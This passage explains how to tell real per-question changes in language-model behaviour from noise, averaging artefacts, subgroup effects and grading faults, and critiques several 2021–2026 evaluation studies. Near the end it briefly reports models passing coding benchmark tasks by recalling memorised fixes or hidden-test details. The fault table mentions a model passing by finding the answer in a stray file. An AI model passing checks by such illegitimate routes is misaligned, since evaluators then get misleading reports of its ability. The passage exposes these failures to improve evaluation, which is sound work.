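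The thesis attributes much of this to how the vector is produced, by averaging the activation differences from all the training questions. If these differences pointed in the same direction, their average would be about as long as a typical difference. When they point in different directions, they partly cancel, leaving a shorter vector that suits few of the questions. Braun found that the individual differences were typically about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. Braun acknowledges that this is a correlation, but developers can compare these lengths before they use a vector.

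Changing the prompt also changed which rows responded to steering. Datasets that were easy to steer with one prompt type were usually easy to steer with the others, but the correlation was much weaker for individual rows, and negative for some pairs of prompt types. Two steering vectors with similar averages can therefore fail on different questions, just as Rane's two conversions of one image classifier failed on different images.

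These studies cover only two models, both small and old by current standards, and one way of building steering vectors. All of the tests are multiple choice. Open-ended writing has no A and B labels to distort the effect, but other surface features might, so the share of bad rows could be higher or lower. Within those limits, the results support the claim that steering usually shifts the average in the intended direction, but they contradict any claim that it works reliably from one question to the next.

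### Smooth curves from sudden changes

An averaged curve can also hide opposite effects on individual rows. Tan and colleagues plot the average logit difference at each steering strength. A steadily rising line is a sign that steering works, but a line with a slope of 0.5 could be the average of 250 rows with slopes of 2.5 and 250 with slopes of −1.5.

Averaging can also change a curve's shape. Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 questions at five points during training, known as checkpoints, and accuracy rises from 10% to 50% in equal steps. This could happen because ten more questions switch from wrong to right at each checkpoint and stay right, so no single question improves gradually. It could also happen because the model's chance of answering each question correctly rises by 10 percentage points at each checkpoint. The expected curve is the same in both cases, but at the last checkpoint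 the first model answers half the questions correctly every time and the other half never, while the second has an even chance on all of them.

The psychologist William Estes pointed out in 1956 that a smooth learning curve averaged over a group doesn't establish that any individual learned smoothly. He still thought such curves were useful, because researchers can test a theory about individuals by checking the average it predicts. For a model evaluation, the simplest check is a grid of right and wrong answers with one row per question and one column per checkpoint, with rows sorted by when the model first got each question right. Sudden, lasting changes form a staircase. If the grid is speckled, the developer needs repeated runs to tell gradual improvement from answers that keep switching.

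### Subgroups in a paired comparison

Uneven effects matter most when the rows that get worse have something in common. A subgroup, also called a slice, is a set of rows that share a property such as topic or answer format. If every row belongs to exactly one subgroup, the overall change is a weighted sum:

overall change = w₁ × change₁ + w₂ × change₂ + …

Each w is a subgroup's share of the rows. In a fully paired comparison, both conditions cover the same rows, so the weights are the same. Therefore, if every subgroup improves, the average must improve too.

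Accuracy can fall sharply in one subgroup while the overall score rises. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 questions in the earlier invented evaluation are about medication doses. The old model gets 40 of these right and the new one gets 10, so accuracy on doses falls from 80% to 20%, and 30 of the 60 lost rows are in this subgroup. On the other 950 questions, the new model gains 80 rows and loses 30, so the overall score still rises from 70% to 72%.

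Live tests are more complicated. In an A/B test, a company sends some users to the old version and others to the new one, so each request gets only one of the two. If the mixture of requests differs, the overall result can contradict every subgroup:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 720 of 800 right (90%) | 460 of 500 right (92%) |
| Hard requests | 100 of 200 right (50%) | 275 of 500 right (55%) |
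| All requests | 820 of 1,000 right (82%) | 735 of 1,000 right (73.5%) |

The new version is better on both easy and hard requests but looks worse overall, because it received more of the hard ones. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. When both versions are scored on the combined mixture of 65% easy and 35% hard requests, the old version gets 76% and the new one gets 79%.

Random assignment keeps the two mixtures roughly equal in a large test. The risk arises when something disturbs that balance. Users may choose the new version, or give up on one version more often than the other. A company may send 1% of its traffic to the new version on a weekday and 50% on a weekend day, then pool the two days.

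A paired evaluation can lose its protection in similar ways. If the new model times out on 40 hard questions and the analyst drops them only from the new model's average, the subgroup weights no longer match. The same happens if the analyst groups rows by a property of the output, such as length, because a question may have a short answer under the old condition and a long one under the new. Each row has to be in the same subgroup for both conditions.

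*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested four automatic checks on an AI agent that handled 50 airline tasks, with five trials per task. The checks raised the success rate by 12.4 points, from 29.6% to 42.0%, or 31 more successful trials. The paper then split the tasks by whether any check had fired during a run, and used the same split for both conditions. The average gain describes neither group well, because tasks on which a check fired gained about 19 points and accounted for 25 of the 31 additional successes, while the others gained 5 points. The interval for the second group includes zero, and the paper doesn't claim an improvement there.

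### Subgroups that nobody has labelled

An analyst can check a subgroup only after recognising it. In 2020, Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described this problem in medical imaging and called it *hidden stratification*. In one of their examples, a model detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and many of the X-rays with the condition showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat it. The model did much worse on patients without a drain. Detection mattered most for these patients because they hadn't yet had that treatment. The dataset's labels didn't distinguish them from patients with a drain.

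Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, measured how much a total can dilute a failure even when the subgroups are known. They work at a company whose AI agent takes food and drink orders. Their test suite has 238 cases, divided by the component that each case tests. They deliberately broke seven components, one at a time:

| Broken component | Cases in its subgroup | Change in subgroup (points) | Change in total (points) |
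|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for out-of-scope requests | 11 | −36.4 | −1.7 |
| Detection of the user's intent | 20 | −25.0 | −4.2 |
| Escalation rules | 16 | −50.0 | −4.6 |
| Security scan | 19 | −63.2 | −5.0 |
| Rewriting of requests | 15 | −80.0 | −5.9 |
| Splitting requests into steps | 11 | −90.9 | −5.9 |
| Matching words to menu items | 21 | −95.2 | −26.5 |

The overall drops are small mostly because the affected subgroups are small. Breaking the out-of-scope filter made 4 of its 11 cases fail, but those 4 are only 1.7% of the 238 cases in the test. This is dilution rather than cancellation, because no gains offset the losses. A subgroup that makes up 5% of a test can't lower the total by more than 5 points, even if the system fails every case in it.

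Zhang and colleagues say that such small drops are easy to miss among run-to-run variation. That is true of many evaluations, but this suite never calls a language model and produces the same result each time. All 238 cases passed beforehand, so even one failure would be a clear signal. Here, the subgroups mainly help engineers find the fault, though they don't always identify it directly. When intent detection broke, 5 of the 20 cases in its own subgroup failed, compared with 5 of the 6 in the factual-question subgroup, which depends on intent detection.

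The authors chose these faults themselves, and the tests for each component were designed to fail if it broke. They also report two less favourable trials, in which they restored faults they had shipped and later fixed. Neither fault changed the result in any subgroup, because no test covered the behaviour. In another past incident, the agent failed to place an order on about half the rounds in the affected period, even though the customer had explicitly confirmed it. An automated quality score barely moved, and human reviewers found the problem. The relevant subgroup had no test cases. The suite now marks empty subgroups as uncovered instead of giving them 100%.

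Other researchers try to find unlabelled subgroups automatically, by searching for groups of similar examples on which a model makes many errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026) proposes one such method and compares it with earlier ones, including Domino and Spotlight. One of its measures is how many of the ten examples that a method ranks as most typical of a subgroup it found belong to a real one. This requires labels for the real subgroups, which an analyst with a new dataset doesn't have.

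Searching also produces false alarms. If an analyst tests 20 unrelated subgroups at the usual 5% threshold and none has changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. A safer approach is to search half of the rows, write down what defines any suspicious subgroup, and test the rows that fit that definition in the other half.

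## Telling a real change in one example from chance

A subgroup usually has several rows to test, but a lost row has only one result from each condition, and either result may have been luck. Language models usually pick each word at random from a set of likely candidates, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. An analyst needs to know how often each model gets a lost row right before calling it a failure of the new model.

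### Pass probability

A row's *pass probability* is how often a model would get the row right over many runs. A *reliable change* is a change in pass probability larger than noise from repeated sampling would explain. Being lost is neither necessary nor sufficient for a row to have changed reliably.

If the pass probability is p, an unchanged model passes on one run and fails on the next with probability p(1 − p). The opposite order is equally likely. *After the Fix* (2026), a study of AI agents, uses the sum of the two, which is the chance that two runs of the same condition disagree:

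chance of disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

This is 50% for a row that the model passes half the time, 18% at a pass probability of 0.9 and 2% at 0.99.

Disagreement of this kind could account for every lost row in the invented evaluation of 1,000 questions. Suppose the old model always gets 580 rows right, always gets 180 wrong and has an even chance on the other 240. The new model differs only in always getting 20 of those 180 right. One run of each would give, on average, 640 rows right under both, 80 gained, 60 lost and 220 wrong under both. These counts match the earlier table, although the new model is no worse on any row. Two models whose answers never vary could produce the same table, and all 60 losses would then be real, so one run of each model isn't enough to tell which case applies.

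Setting the temperature to zero makes a model always choose its most likely next word, but it doesn't remove all chance variation, because the rounding differences that Kübler and colleagues describe remain. A model's answer can depend on which other requests the server handles in the same batch. Kübler and colleagues cite work on reasoning models in which accuracy shifted by up to 9% under changes that in theory should have had no effect.

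Run-to-run variation also affects averages. Wang calls this variation *prediction noise* and distinguishes it from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. When two models answer the same questions, prediction noise is typically larger than data noise, so averaging several runs per question makes the comparison much more precise. On HumanEval, the smallest significant lead is about 8 points with pairing alone and 2 to 4 points when runs are also averaged.

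Extra runs and extra questions can't replace each other, though. Ten runs on 100 questions still cover only 100 questions, so the data noise remains. The bootstrap, a common way to put an interval around a score, repeatedly redraws a sample from the rows already tested. *After the Fix*, which ran each task once per condition, notes that its resampling shows how much the result depends on the mix of tasks, not how reliably an agent would repeat it.

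### Fifty copies of each model

The idea of comparing pass probabilities row by row goes back to Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* They studied whether a larger model is better on every example or only on average. They used BERT, an early language model that developers pretrain on plain text and then finetune on labelled examples of one task. A finetuned BERT classifier has no sampling step, so they studied randomness in training, where a number called the seed fixes choices such as the order of the data.

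The main test was MNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and judges whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. With one copy of each model, BERT-LARGE was worse than the next size down, BERT-BASE, on 4.5% of rows and better on 7%. But finetuning the same pretrained model twice with different seeds changed about 8% of its predictions, although accuracy differed by only 0.1%. Much of the apparent difference between the two sizes could therefore have come from the seeds.

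The researchers call pass probability "instance accuracy". To measure it, they pretrained ten models of each of five sizes and finetuned each one five times, which gave 50 finetuned models per size. A row's estimated pass probability at a given size is the share of those 50 models that got it right.

Fifty models still leave some error in the estimate, so a row can look worse for the larger size by chance. They measured how often this happens with a random baseline. Take ten small and ten large models, and split them into two mixed groups with five of each size. The groups have the same make-up, so any difference between them on a row is due to chance. They then chose a cutoff, such as a fall of 0.4, and compared how many rows fell that far in the real comparison and in the baseline:

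share of rows truly worse ≥ share past the cutoff − baseline share past the cutoff

The inequality holds on average if the models are independent. On a row where the larger size is at least as good, the real comparison is no more likely than the baseline to show a large drop. Such rows can't push the right-hand side above zero, so any excess must come from rows where the larger size is truly worse.

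From BERT-MINI, the smallest size, to BERT-LARGE, the largest, 4.22% of MNLI rows fell by at least 0.4, against 0.35% in the baseline. The difference of 3.87 percentage points means that BERT-LARGE was worse on at least about 4% of rows, although its average accuracy was 10 points higher. Treating all 50 models as independent gave a higher figure of 6%. But models finetuned from the same pretrained copy aren't independent, so Zhong and colleagues combined each set of five into one prediction for the 4% estimate. They estimate that choosing the cutoff with the largest difference inflates the bound by at most about a tenth. Their blind check of the labels found that mislabelled rows explain some of the losses but not all.

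The method can establish that many rows got worse without identifying which ones. When Zhong and colleagues tested each row separately on the same data, they could confirm losses on only 1.9% of rows between the smallest and largest model sizes, and on none between BERT-BASE and BERT-LARGE. Their own method gave 4.0% and 1.2% for the same comparisons. Presenting a particular row as an example of failure requires the more demanding row-level evidence.

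Their pass probability also describes a training recipe, not a finished model. If BERT-LARGE is reliably worse on a row, large models trained this way tend to fail it, but a particular copy may get it right every time. A developer choosing between two finished models can run each one repeatedly instead of retraining with new seeds.

### A test for every row

Suppose the old model passes a row in 8 runs out of 10 and the new one in 3. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 7% that chance would divide the 11 passes at least this unevenly if both models were equally likely to pass, so even this drop is not significant at the usual 5% threshold. With one run per model, no result can be significant. With 50 runs per model and the same proportions, 40 passes against 15, the probability is below 1 in 100,000.

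Repeating this test for every row produces false alarms, as searching many subgroups does. With 300 unchanged rows, chance alone could flag up to 15 on average. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows for this by controlling the false-discovery rate, the expected share of flagged rows that are false alarms. It works in three steps:

1. Sort the rows by p-value, the probability from Fisher's test, with the smallest first.
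2. Find the last row whose p-value is no larger than 5% × its position in the list / the number of rows.
3. Flag that row and every row above it.

If 60 of 300 rows qualify, the cutoff is 5% × 60 / 300, or 0.01. About three of 300 unchanged rows would fall below that cutoff by chance, and three is 5% of the 60 that qualify.

A statistically significant change can still be too small to matter, especially with many runs. Analysts can add a minimum effect size, for example by counting a row only if its pass rate changes by at least 0.2. Because this minimum can't be determined by a statistical test, they have to choose it based on how much a change would harm users.

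Analysts can check the whole procedure by shuffling the condition labels. For each row, they pool the results from both models, split them at random into two equal sets, and label one "old" and the other "new", so any difference between the sets is due to chance. Repeating all the steps on many shuffled copies shows how many rows the procedure flags when nothing has changed. These counts form a null distribution, and analysts often quote its 95th percentile, the count that only one shuffle in 20 exceeds.

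The shuffle has to mix a row's individual old and new runs. If the analyst instead swaps the whole set of old results with the whole set of new ones, a fall from 8 passes to 3 becomes a rise from 3 to 8. The size of the change stays the same and only its direction is random, so the analyst can't use the null to tell whether noise produced the change.

### Ten runs per row

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the idea to finished language models. Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. The paper compared Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6%, and Qwen 2.5 7B with Qwen3 8B, where it rose from 44.9% to 47.7%.

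Cacioli used the Reliable Change Index instead of Fisher's test. Clinical psychologists developed the index to judge whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error. It is the change in a row's pass rate divided by a standard error, and the change is considered reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Over the whole test, 11.0% of rows reliably improved and 10.3% reliably got worse for Llama, while 15.3% improved and 12.7% got worse for Qwen. Most rows had not reliably changed, and the small net gain for each model was the difference between much larger shares of rows that improved and rows that got worse.

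The counts are probably too high, because the index uses one standard error for all 2,000 rows. For Llama it is 0.085, so any change above 0.167 counts as reliable. With ten runs, pass rates move in steps of 0.1, which means that a difference of two runs is enough. The right standard error depends on the row's pass probability:

standard error of the difference = √(2p(1 − p) / number of runs per model)

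For a row with a 50% chance of passing, 1.96 standard errors of the difference between two sets of ten runs is 0.44, more than twice the Llama threshold. The last column below shows how often two sets of ten runs would differ by at least two passes when the row's pass probability hasn't changed.

| Pass probability | 1.96 standard errors, 10 runs | 1.96 standard errors, 50 runs | Unchanged rows that differ by two or more passes in 10 |
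|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 24% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 1% |

A threshold of 0.167 suits a row that the model passes about 96% or 4% of the time. It is this low because Llama 3 got 1,430 of the 2,000 questions either always right or always wrong. These rows have almost no run-to-run noise, so they lower the single standard error that Cacioli applies to every row. Cacioli considers the threshold conservative because a version with separate standard errors by difficulty flagged more rows. But the binomial calculation suggests that the threshold is too low for any row of medium difficulty.

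Many of the changes are too large for chance to explain. Among the flagged rows, the median change was 0.50 for Llama and 0.90 for Qwen, so at least half of the flagged rows in each pair would meet even the strictest threshold in the table. The study is good evidence that some individual rows changed a lot, but it doesn't reliably show how many did. The Llama counts also conflict. The paper reports 591 changed rows among the 952 left after excluding rows that were always right or always wrong under both models, but its percentages for all 2,000 rows come to only 426.

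Cacioli also compares the counts of gains and losses with a null distribution from shuffled labels. Qwen's 306 gains exceeded the null's 95th percentile of 299, but its 254 losses did not, and Cacioli concludes that shuffled labels alone could produce that many losses. For Llama, the 321 gains and 270 losses both exceeded a null value of 229.

These comparisons probably don't test for noise. The paper says only that it used "block-level permutations", but its null values match what swapping each row's whole set of runs would produce. If a coin toss decided whether each of Qwen's 560 changed rows was a gain or a loss, the 95th percentile for losses would be about 299, and for 426 changed Llama rows it would be about 230. If the paper did permute the data this way, Qwen's losses fell below the null value because they were fewer than half of the changes. Those losses may well be real, and the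 counts that did exceed the null may still include a good deal of noise.

Cacioli also compared the index with an ordinary evaluation, using one run of each Llama model at temperature zero. This evaluation flagged 329 rows as gained or lost, but 83 of them (25%) had not reliably changed according to the index. That 25% is a share of the flagged rows, although the abstract describes it as falsely flagging "25% of unchanged items". The 83 rows are only 5% of the roughly 1,570 that had not reliably changed. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 rows that had changed according to the index. Because the index's threshold is so low, some of those 179 were probably noise rather than real changes.

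The paper recommends at least three runs per row instead of one. Three runs may be enough to rank rows by difficulty, but they can't show that a particular row has changed. If the old model passes all three and the new one fails all three, Fisher's exact test still gives a p-value of 0.1.

### Regression to the mean

In both of Cacioli's comparisons, the new model tended to do better on rows that the old model usually failed and worse on rows that the old model usually passed. For Llama, 163 of the 454 lowest-scoring rows improved and none declined, while 105 of the 187 highest-scoring rows declined and none improved. A reader might conclude that the new model had learned the hard questions and forgotten the easy ones.

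Some of this pattern would appear even if nothing had changed. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each of 100 rows right. It gets about 50 right on the first run, then gets about 25 of those wrong and about 25 of the other 50 right on the second. Rows selected for high scores look worse on the next run, and rows selected for low scores look better, because the selection favoured lucky or unlucky results. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

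Cacioli's exclusions add to the effect. A row that Llama 3 always failed stayed in the analysis only if Llama 3.1 passed it at least once, so every one of these rows that stayed had to improve. Cacioli acknowledges regression to the mean but argues that it can't explain the subject results, since Llama 3.1 did worse in physics and Qwen3 did worse in law. The argument is fair, because chance should produce roughly as many gains as losses within each subject.

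Regression to the mean particularly affects lost rows, because an analyst selects them for a good result from the old model and a bad one from the new. In the version of the invented evaluation where no row had got worse, the new model would pass about half of the 60 lost rows on a second attempt. A developer who had changed the prompt in the meantime might think the change had fixed about 30 failures. To avoid this mistake, the analyst can rerun both models on the lost rows and calculate pass rates from the new runs only.

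### Fifty runs per row on commercial models

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026), the most recent of these studies and the one with the most runs per row, compared three OpenAI models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers often have to move to a newer model when the vendor retires the old one, so they need to know which requests will stop working. The test had 900 rows: 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and 300 prompts from IFBench, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions. Each model answered each row 50 times in late July or August 2026, with the same settings throughout.

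They called a row reliably better or worse if it passed Fisher's test with false-discovery control at 5% and its pass rate had moved by at least 0.2. They called the remaining rows practically equivalent if the 95% interval for the change lay entirely between −0.2 and 0.2, and inconclusive otherwise. This separates rows with good evidence of little change from rows where the evidence is too weak to tell.

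| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 24.7% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
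| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 23.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 21.7% |

All nine comparisons contain reliable gains and reliable losses. The average rose in six of them, but in each of those, between 4.4% and 8.3% of rows got reliably worse. The nine comparisons aren't independent, because the direct move from 5.4 to Sol reuses the same answers as the two smaller steps.

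On IFBench, accuracy rose from 62.8% with GPT-5.4 to 64.6% with GPT-5.5, a gain of 1.9 points before rounding. The extra runs showed that 34 of the 300 prompts became reliably better, 25 became reliably worse, and 167 were practically equivalent. The other 74 were inconclusive. About 65 prompts passed the significance test before the minimum effect size was applied, so the cutoff was a p-value near 0.01. If GPT-5.4 passed a prompt half the time, the pass rate had to change by more than 0.25 to meet that cutoff. Many of the 74 inconclusive prompts could have changed by less than that.

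The minimum effect size makes little difference here. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the share of reliably worse prompts from 8.3% to 9.0%, and raising it to 0.25 lowers the share to 7.3%. These figures use IFBench's strict scoring, which also fails some answers for small formatting errors.

Xu and Wu then picked one of the 50 runs at random for each row and model, to match the data an ordinary evaluation would have. On IFBench, GPT-5.5 gained 42 rows and lost 19 relative to 5.4, a net change of +7.7 points. McNemar's z is 2.9, so a developer would have reported a significant improvement about four times as large as the one measured over 50 runs. The answers picked for GPT-5.5 were probably better than its average by chance, because they also exaggerated the drop from 5.5 to Sol, which came out at −7.3 points instead of −3.9.

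The single runs are an even weaker guide to individual rows. Across all nine comparisons, they compare with the 50-run results as follows:

| Result over 50 runs | Gained in the single runs | Lost in the single runs | No flip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably better | 120 | 8 | 127 | 255 |
| Reliably worse | 10 | 87 | 105 | 202 |
| Practically equivalent | 25 | 26 | 1,817 | 1,868 |
| Inconclusive | 66 | 54 | 255 | 375 |
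| Total | 221 | 175 | 2,304 | 2,700 |

The single runs produced 396 flips, and 207 of these (52%) matched a reliable change in the same direction. Of the 175 lost rows, 87 were reliably worse, so a row lost in a comparison of one run of each model had about an even chance of being reliably worse. Of the other 88, 54 were inconclusive, and some of these may have got worse by an amount too small to confirm with 50 runs. Another 26 had hardly changed, and 8 had reliably improved.

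The single runs also missed 232 of the 457 reliable changes, which produced no flip. If a row's pass probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, one run of each model has a 45% chance of showing a loss, a 50% chance of showing no flip and a 5% chance of showing a gain. Rerunning only the rows lost in a first pass would confirm or dismiss those losses, but it would not find the losses that the first pass missed.

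Xu and Wu's null does mix individual runs, and its 95th percentile was zero flagged rows in all nine comparisons. Their conclusion that every change they flagged is above the noise floor is too strong. When nothing has changed, any flagged row is a false discovery, so controlling the false discovery rate at 5% ensures that at least 95% of shuffles flag no rows. The zero is a useful sign that the procedure works as intended, but it was close to guaranteed. When some rows have changed, the same 5% rate would allow roughly 20 of the 457 flagged changes to be false. The true number is probably smaller, because Fisher's test tends to be conservative.

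The percentages also depend on how Xu and Wu chose the benchmarks. They tried eleven candidates on 30 rows each and kept only those where at least 35% of the rows had a pass rate between 0.1 and 0.9 for at least one model. MMLU-Pro didn't qualify, with only 2 such rows out of 30. The selection makes sense, since a row that every model always passes can't reveal a change, but it means the 4% to 8% range isn't an estimate of how many of a developer's own requests would get worse. All three models come from one vendor, so other companies' upgrades may behave differently.

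The order of the queries is another weakness, which Xu and Wu don't list among their limitations. They collected all of GPT-5.4's answers first, then GPT-5.5's and then Sol's, over about two weeks. If OpenAI changed its servers or software during that time, the effect would look like a difference between models. Neither Fisher's test nor the shuffled null could detect this, because both assume that only the model differs between the two sets of runs. Alternating between the models during collection would have spread any such change across all three.

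## Checking the labels, the grader and the run

Running each model 50 times can show that a low score on a row is repeatable, but not that the score is right. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer will be marked wrong on all 50 runs, and Fisher's test will show a highly significant decline. Repeated passes can also be wrong, because a program with a serious bug can pass its tests every time. Before calling a lost row a failure of the new model, an analyst has to check how both models got their scores.

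### Four faults

| Fault | Example | Effect on the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | The key gives 1859 for the opening of the Suez Canal. The old model answers 1859 and the new one answers 1869, which is correct. | A real gain appears as a lost row. If both models answer 1869, both score 0 and the row shows no change. |
| Grader rejects a correct output | The key is "102" and the grader compares text exactly. A model answers "one hundred and two". | In the new model's column, this adds lost rows and hides gains. In the old model's column, it adds gained rows and hides losses. |
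| Grader accepts a bad output | A program passes every test but erases the user's settings, which no test covers. | In the new model's column, this adds gained rows and hides losses. In the old model's column, it adds lost rows and hides gains. |
| Broken or illegitimate run | The server times out before the model answers, or the model finds the answer in a file that should not have been there. | A broken run has the same effect as a wrongly rejected output, and an illegitimate pass the same effect as a wrongly accepted one. |

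Mistakes in how the old model was scored are easy to overlook because the analyst is looking for what went wrong with the new model. If a lax test passed a bad answer from the old model and the new model's answer fails, the row counts as lost even though both answers were bad.

These faults can distort a list of lost rows far more than they distort an average. Suppose a grader rejects a share r of correct outputs and accepts a share f of wrong ones, at random and at the same rates for both models. A model with true accuracy a then gets:

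measured accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting the old model's measured accuracy from the new one's gives:

measured net change = true net change × (1 − r − f)

With r at 5% and f at 10%, the 2-point gain in the invented evaluation of 1,000 questions shrinks only to 1.7 points, but the row counts change much more. The graded results would show about 119 gained rows instead of 80, and 102 lost rows instead of 60. Only about 51 of those 102 are real losses. In about 30 others, both models were right but the grader rejected the new model's answer, and in about 20, both were wrong but the grader accepted the old model's answer.

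An analyst who corrects these mistakes has to review the gained rows as well as the lost ones, because correcting only the lost rows can easily make the average less accurate. Reviewing only the 102 lost rows and removing the 51 false losses would leave 119 gains and 51 losses, a net change of 6.8 points, which is more than three times the true figure.

Real grading mistakes are less random than this. A test that requires one function name rejects nearly every correct program that uses another, whichever model wrote it. The row then counts as wrong under both conditions and never appears among the losses. The average can also mislead if the grader's error rate differs between the models. If the grader rejected 8% of the new model's correct answers but still 5% of the old model's, the new model would score 69.0% against 69.5%, and a real improvement would look like a slight decline.

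### A blind check of lost rows

Wrong labels should be more common among lost rows than in the rest of a test, because a better model that repeatedly disagrees with the key may be right. Zhong and colleagues checked whether wrong labels could explain why BERT-LARGE did worse than the much smaller BERT-MINI on some rows. They took the rows where the pass probability was at least 0.9 lower for the large model, which means the small model was almost always right and the large one almost always wrong.

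One author then judged 100 rows each from MNLI, SST-2 (whether a piece of text is positive or negative) and QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing). A coin toss decided whether each row came from the lost rows or from the rest of the test, which served as a control group. The author didn't know which group a row came from. Someone who knew that a row counted against the larger model might have looked harder for a fault in its label.

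| Task | Rows | Label correct | Label debatable but reasonable | Label wrong | Annotator unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Lost | 66% | 17% | 9% | 5% |
| MNLI | Control | 86% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| SST-2 | Lost | 55% | 8% | 10% | 25% |
| SST-2 | Control | 88% | 4% | 0% | 6% |
| QQP | Lost | 60% | 26% | 10% | 2% |
| QQP | Control | 87% | 10% | 1% | 0% |

On all three tasks, the lost rows had fewer clearly correct labels than the controls. On MNLI, 34% of the lost rows lacked a clearly correct label, but so did 14% of the controls, so bad labels probably don't explain all of those losses. Most of the difference on MNLI comes from debatable labels, and outright errors were only slightly more common than in the controls. When a label is debatable, the larger model's answer may be as defensible as the answer key.

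Bad labels still can't explain all the losses. The rows that fell by at least 0.9 made up 0.91% of MNLI, and keeping only the 66% with clearly correct labels leaves about 0.6%. The random baseline at that cutoff was about one row in seven million, so chance can't explain the remainder either. A second author repeated the check and reached the same qualitative result. The authors saw no pattern by eye in the correctly labelled rows, and neither their reading nor the numbers explained why the larger model failed on them.

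The percentages are rough because each group had only about 50 rows per task. They also cover only the rows with the most extreme losses, and the labels may be better or worse among rows with milder declines.

### Strict and loose scoring

A grader can also be too strict for one use and right for another. IFBench, the instruction-following test that Xu and Wu used in their 50-run comparison of OpenAI models, has two official scores. Strict scoring applies each check to the answer as the model wrote it. Loose scoring first runs a fixed set of clean-up steps to remove surface formatting, such as marks around the answer that the strict check doesn't expect, and then applies the same checks.

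| Model | Strict score | Loose minus strict (points) | Answers that failed only on format, out of 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8% | 6.3 | 945 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6% | 5.1 | 771 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.7% | 9.0 | 1,352 |

From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the score falls by 3.9 points under strict scoring but only 0.04 under loose scoring. Nearly all of the strict decline comes from format failures. The number of answers that Xu and Wu class as simply wrong barely changed, from 4,528 to 4,534. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, the strict score falls by 2.0 points, but the gap between the loose and strict scores grows by 2.7 points, so the loose score rises by about 0.7.

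The strict score matters to developers whose software reads the model's output automatically, since an answer their program can't read is as useless to them as a wrong one. Xu and Wu use it as their main measure for this reason. The loose score is more relevant when a person reads the answer, or when the developer can add the same clean-up steps to the software. Not every strict failure is a grader fault, because IFBench tests whether models follow exact instructions. But developers would be wrong to conclude from the strict score that Sol understands instructions less well than GPT-5.5.

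The 0.04-point change is an average, so anyone relying on the loose score would need to recalculate how many rows are reliably better and how many are reliably worse from the answers Xu and Wu released.

Format problems also affect SuperGPQA, the knowledge test Xu and Wu use, although they call failures to extract an answer negligible. GPT-5.5 had 371 unreadable answers out of 25,000 and Sol had 288. If all of these contained the right answer, the drop would explain 0.3 points of Sol's 1.4-point gain. This is an upper limit, and the true share is probably smaller.

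### Audits of coding and maths benchmarks

Faults like these are common even in prominent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks based on problems reported in open-source Python projects. A model has to change the project's code to fix the problem, and the grader then runs tests that the model can't see. OpenAI published the set in 2024 after having three software engineers screen each task.

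OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of the 138 tasks in a new audit (59.4%). At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests enforce details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests check for behaviour that the description leaves out. One of these tasks came from a code change that fixed three problems, and its tests cover all three although its description covers only one. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous flaws.

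The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which were those its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. Unfair tests are likely to be concentrated in that group. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362. A task that o3 solved consistently probably doesn't have tests that reject every reasonable fix, but it could have tests that let bad fixes through, which an audit of failures is poorly suited to finding.

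Unfair tests can also produce false gains. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes that matched what the hidden tests required. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some original fixes or specific task wording from memory. A new model that had memorised more of the benchmark could pass rows that an old one failed without being better at fixing software.

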